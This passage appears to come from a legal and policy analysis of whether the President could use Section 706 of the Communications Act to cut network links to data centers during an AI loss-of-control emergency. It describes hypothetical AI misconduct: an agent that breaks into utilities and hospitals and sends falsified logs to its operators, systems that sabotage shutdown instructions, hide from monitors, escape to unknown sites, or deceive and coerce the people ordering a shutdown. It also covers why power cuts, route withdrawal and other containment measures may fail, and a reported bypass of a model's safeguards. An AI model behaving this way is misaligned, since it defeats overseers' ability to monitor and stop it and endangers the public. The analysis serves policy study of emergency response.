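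Only three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine and rejected an exception for emergencies. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. Roberts noted that the Court had already rejected a similar argument about emergencies in its 2023 student loan decision, which also involved an emergency statute. Justice Kavanaugh, whose dissent Justices Thomas and Alito joined, wanted an exception for foreign affairs. A President responding to a foreign attack might therefore win votes that would be unavailable if the danger came from an American company's own model.

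The tariff ruling gives the owner two arguments. First, Roberts considered it significant that no President had used the emergency law for tariffs in half a century, and Section 706 has no known use against a computer in more than ninety years. Second, the majority interpreted "regulate" in light of the words around it, and the words around "device" in subsection (c) concern radio stations, radio frequencies and navigation.

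The government would answer that Section 706 expressly allows closures, whereas the emergency law never mentions tariffs. It could add that the tariff case involved Congress's power to tax, which Roberts treated as a special reason for caution, and that the government had put the stakes of that case in the trillions of dollars. Closing one data center for a week might not be a major question, but closing every data center that runs a frontier model almost certainly would be, and so would the licensing program that LawAI considered.

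Judges have already raised the major questions doctrine in a dispute over the Communications Act and the internet. When a Sixth Circuit panel put the FCC's net neutrality rules on hold in August 2024, it called the status of broadband providers "likely a major question". The law firm Davis Polk noted in *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* that the final ruling did not decide the point, because the court had already found against the FCC on the meaning of the statute.

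The most recent published opinion on using the Act against AI companies is negative. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) asked whether the Trump administration could force companies to submit frontier models for government review before release. They dismissed the Communications Act and the emergency law from the tariff case in two sentences, because using either law would require "stretched interpretations" that courts would probably reject. They did not discuss Section 706 specifically. That section allows emergency closures, but it contains nothing like a standing duty to submit models that have not yet caused any harm. Their conclusion therefore counts heavily against a licensing program under Section 706 and much less against a wartime order to cut a data center's fiber.

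### Free speech and the first days of a lawsuit

The owner could also argue that the order violated the First Amendment. Courts have treated source code as protected expression, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules that barred people from publishing encryption software. LawAI thinks the argument may be weaker for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because they control what a computer does and no human can read them.

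A related question arose when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic provide its Claude model without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explained that forcing the company to retrain the model might compel it to express values it rejects, if training choices count as editorial choices. He said it was unsettled whether they do. In 2024 the Supreme Court recognized some algorithmic curation as protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle extends.

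A closure order would stop the model's output and cut off its users, but it would not make the company express anything. The strength of the owner's challenge would therefore depend largely on the President's reason. If the model was breaking into power companies, the government could argue that it was stopping dangerous conduct, not speech. If the President disliked the model's answers, the owner would have a much stronger case. Joyce worries about that kind of abuse, such as a President threatening to close mobile networks unless they stop carrying unwelcome news. Other customers who shared the fiber could bring their own claims, since they would lose their connection without having done anything wrong.

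Section 706 provides no special procedure for challenging an order. Another part of the Act gives radio license holders a fast appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, and Conaty suggests adapting it for priority orders. Without such an appeal, the owner of a data center ordered to close would have to ask a trial court for a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein expected that a company facing an order under the Defense Production Act would comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and then seek a restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. Willful disobedience is also a crime under Section 706, so the owner would probably close the data center first and sue afterward. A judge would then have to decide whether to let a possibly dangerous model back online because of a dispute about the word "device" or "facility", and few judges would want to do that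 during the emergency.

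## The case for and against using Section 706 in an AI emergency

A President might issue a closure order even on doubtful legal grounds, because few judges would undo it in its first days. The case for or against issuing one then depends on whether it would stop the AI system and what other harm it would do. No published proposal appears to recommend using Section 706 against an AI system, so the argument for doing so has to come from the statute's terms.

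### The argument for an order

Section 706 is already law, and after issuing the proclamation the President can use it without a vote in Congress, a hearing or a court order. A single order can cover many private network owners, including companies that have no contract with the AI developer, and willfully disobeying it is a crime. The order would also work without the developer's cooperation, and even if nobody could control the model's software anymore.

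The ladder of responses that Colgan and colleagues drew up shows where such an order could help.

| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection and monitoring | Developer, or the company deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2. Voluntary disconnection and withdrawal of credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system holds passwords or accounts that nobody knows about |
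| 3. Shutdown of the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4. Shutdown of the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Companies that carry internet traffic, internet exchanges, the data center operator | Many private parties control the paths, one missed path is a problem, and the legal authorities are ill-suited, untested or both |
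| 6. Disconnection from the electricity grid | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the facility running, or the system uses computers abroad |

To illustrate the problem, Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the resulting AI agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's original developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the hardware it runs on.

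An order under subsection (d), the wire power, could require every network company serving a data center to disconnect it. Without an order, officials would have to persuade each company separately. Disconnection also has an advantage over cutting the electricity, because a generator can replace grid power but not a network link. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

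The example also shows the argument's main weakness. No hostile state is involved, so subsection (d) would probably be unavailable, and subsection (c) would do little about traffic that runs through cables. Colgan and colleagues suggest that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a far worse emergency. A statute matters more in a moderate one, where companies would want to see lawful authority before disconnecting a paying customer. Section 706 fits that case only if a foreign government is behind the attack.

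### What an order would achieve

To carry out even a valid order, officials would need to know which building to disconnect. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host an escaped system are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that could have trained it. Colgan and colleagues think that cutting the power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order. Cutting the cables is unlikely to work for the same reason.

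Officials might also hesitate. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a study from the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. A President would have to decide without an agreed standard, perhaps using monitoring data that the AI system had falsified. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable system might persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

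If copies of the AI were running abroad, the President could not use Section 706 to close the buildings that housed them. The President could order American cable landing stations to close, which would make it harder for those copies to reach the United States but would not stop them from running. If copies were running at unknown sites inside the country, the only way to disconnect them all would be to disconnect nearly everyone.

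Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, also from RAND, examined three ways to shut down the internet worldwide:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew this information, most of the internet would become unreachable. The American ones might be able to cut the United States off from the rest of the world, but Vermeer thinks most of the largest companies are based elsewhere.
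- **Disabling the address directory.** Twelve organizations operate the root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Disconnecting the physical links.** There are more than 1,000 internet exchanges, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still carry some.

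Vermeer concluded that none of these was likely to work reliably against a capable AI system that had spread around the world. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to one data center or isolating part of a network. His findings are therefore strong evidence against treating Section 706 as a switch for the whole internet, but they don't show whether disconnecting one building would work.

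The harms would also differ greatly. Vermeer warned that shutting down the internet without preparation would disrupt financial systems, public safety, traffic control, military operations and the industrial controls that run critical infrastructure. Hospitals could lose access to patient records held in remote data centers, and shops might be unable to take card payments. The people trying to remove the AI system would have to coordinate without the internet. During a war, the President could use subsection (a) to give their messages priority, but that would not help on lines the government had closed.

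Removing the AI system would be a separate task from closing the network. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from neutralization, which eliminates the threat. If officials restored the network too early, dormant copies could start up again and the emergency would start over. A closure order can give officials more time to respond, but Section 706 provides no plan for how to use that time.

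Gruetzemacher also recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidental failures, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to intervene. Engineers would install and test the breakers in advance, much as stock exchanges prepare trading halts. An order that requires a presidential proclamation would be too slow for that kind of accident.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The federal government has already made a company withdraw frontier models within hours, without using Section 706. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter ordered the company to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it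 withdrew both models for everyone.

The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. These rules cover technology as well as goods, and treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a license requirement at once, without the usual public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

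Export controls were an imperfect legal fit. A model's weights are the clearest example of exportable technology, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet, and in January the House had passed a bill to extend them to remote access. The government could argue that some of the models' answers, such as information that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, were themselves controlled technology. To justify blocking every foreign user, it would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers.

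David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. According to Sacks, the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic, however, described the flaw as narrow. It said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

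The government reportedly had no plans to restrict competing models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. Both sides signaled that they wanted a quick settlement. The block was temporary, and by July 23 Roll Call was describing it in the past tense.

The episode weakens the claim that a President would need Section 706 to act quickly against a company that still controls its model. The letter required no proclamation or national emergency, and it took effect the same evening. But it worked because Anthropic was able and willing to switch the models off, and an export letter would do little against an agent running on someone else's machines.

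### The AI Kill Switch Act

Reps. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before issuing an order. The Secretary would have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

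- An AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It escaped control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

The Secretary could then order the company to take proportionate action, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the system down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records for investigators. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

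The bill would require companies to build the means of shutdown before an emergency, which Section 706 does not. It covers systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These thresholds would probably exclude the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example. The developer that licensed the model might be covered, but it would have no way to stop the agent.

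Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, objected that the government could shut down AI technology "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, given the required finding, the report to Congress and the right to go to court. But the fourth kind of incident is broad, because models pursue unintended goals in many minor ways. The requirement of proportionate action would have to prevent a small failure from leading to a full shutdown.

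The Washington Examiner commentary *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismissed the scenarios behind the bill as science fiction. A sudden shutdown could harm services that depend on a model. To address this, the bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and to consider requiring companies to be able to switch to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

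DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) pointed out that the bill still depends on the cooperation of private companies, and that models might one day be able to bypass the switch. Orders under the bill would bind the company that runs the AI system, but not the owners of the networks around it. The bill would therefore strengthen the third step of the ladder and leave the fifth unchanged.

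The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) noted that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. So it is unclear whether the bill would have covered the breach that prompted it. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

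### Warnings of abuse

Most published warnings about Section 706 concern censorship. In a 2020 Brookings commentary, Wheeler imagined President Trump announcing new evidence of foreign interference in an election and using it to justify shutting down or restricting the internet. He returned to the subject in *Donald Trump has threatened to shut down broadcasters, but can he?* (2024), after Trump had called for NBC, ABC and CBS to lose their licenses. Wheeler doubted that courts could respond in time, because they act slowly and only after the fact. He wanted Congress to hold hearings on whether the law has enough safeguards.

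A President might get the same result without issuing an order, by threatening mobile networks in the way Joyce described in his JURIST commentary. A company that gave in to a private threat would have no order to challenge in court, and the President would not have to proclaim an emergency or pay compensation. A President could similarly pressure an AI company to change its model's answers by threatening to close networks that its data centers depended on.

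In his essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Conaty fears that wartime priority orders could slow traffic in ways users might not notice. He points out that "the continuance of a war" has no workable definition, and that the FCC's rules circularly define a wartime emergency as one that permits the use of these same powers. He also cites the Trump administration's use of the Alien Enemies Act, an old wartime law, to deport Venezuelan gang members. He would tie the meaning of "war" to the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 law on the use of military force, and add an express ban on censorship.

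These fears apply to an AI emergency because outsiders may be unable to tell whether the danger is real. In the June dispute, the government and Anthropic gave incompatible accounts of the same flaw, while the government took no action against similar models. A President could invoke Section 706 on equally contested evidence, and the section does not require the administration to show anyone that evidence before closing a network.

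### Bills to limit or repeal the powers

Members of Congress have proposed both repealing the closure powers and keeping them under tighter limits. The *Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act of 2020*, which Senators Rand Paul, Ron Wyden and Gary Peters introduced that September, would have deleted subsections (c) through (g). According to MeriTalk's *New Legislation Would Stop White House From Unplugging Telecom*, Reps. Tulsi Gabbard and Thomas Massie led the bill in the House.

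That repeal would have left the President with no power under Section 706 to close or take over anything in an AI emergency. The President could still have used the armed forces against physical obstruction of communications and given responders' messages priority during a war, though Conaty considers the priority power open to abuse.

Reps. Anna Eshoo and Morgan Griffith instead proposed limiting the President's power, as Next TV's *Bill Would Check POTUS Power Over Networks* reported. According to Rep. Eshoo's office, their bill would let the President use Section 706 only against an imminent and specific threat to human life or national security, and the action would have to be narrowly tailored and the least restrictive available. The President would have to notify congressional leaders and senior officials within 12 hours. The action would lapse after 48 hours unless three-fifths of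 each house approved it, including at least a quarter of the minority party.

This bill would still allow a President to cut the fiber to one dangerous data center if the existing conditions of subsection (d) were also met. It would not extend the wire power to emergencies with no threat of war. It would protect companies from lawsuits for obeying an order, which might make network owners quicker to comply. Subsection (d) does not expressly provide that protection now.

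Two days could be enough to seek a court order, which Colgan and colleagues consider the most realistic route when companies refuse to act. Two days would probably not be enough to find every copy of an escaped system. If Congress did not approve the action, the President could act again only in "a completely separate and distinct circumstance", and the reappearance of the same AI system might not qualify.

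Later proposals have mostly followed the repeal approach. Paul's REPUBLIC Act, a broader bill on emergency powers that he first introduced in 2019, passed a Senate committee in September 2024. His office said in *HSGAC Passes Dr. Rand Paul's Bipartisan REPUBLIC Act* (2024) that the act would end the President's ability to seize control of communications infrastructure. Paul offered the act again as an amendment in January 2025. In September 2025, Rep. Brendan Boyle included a version in his *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025), with a section on the Communications Act's war powers. None of these bills has become law.

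The REPUBLIC Act would leave the President other emergency powers, but most would expire after 30 days without Congress's approval, according to the text in the Congressional Record (2025). Emergencies that rely only on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be exempt. The export controls that the Commerce Department probably used against Anthropic do not depend on a declared emergency, so a President could still use them to stop a company that controls its model. The President would need some other authority to make network owners disconnect a model that had escaped.
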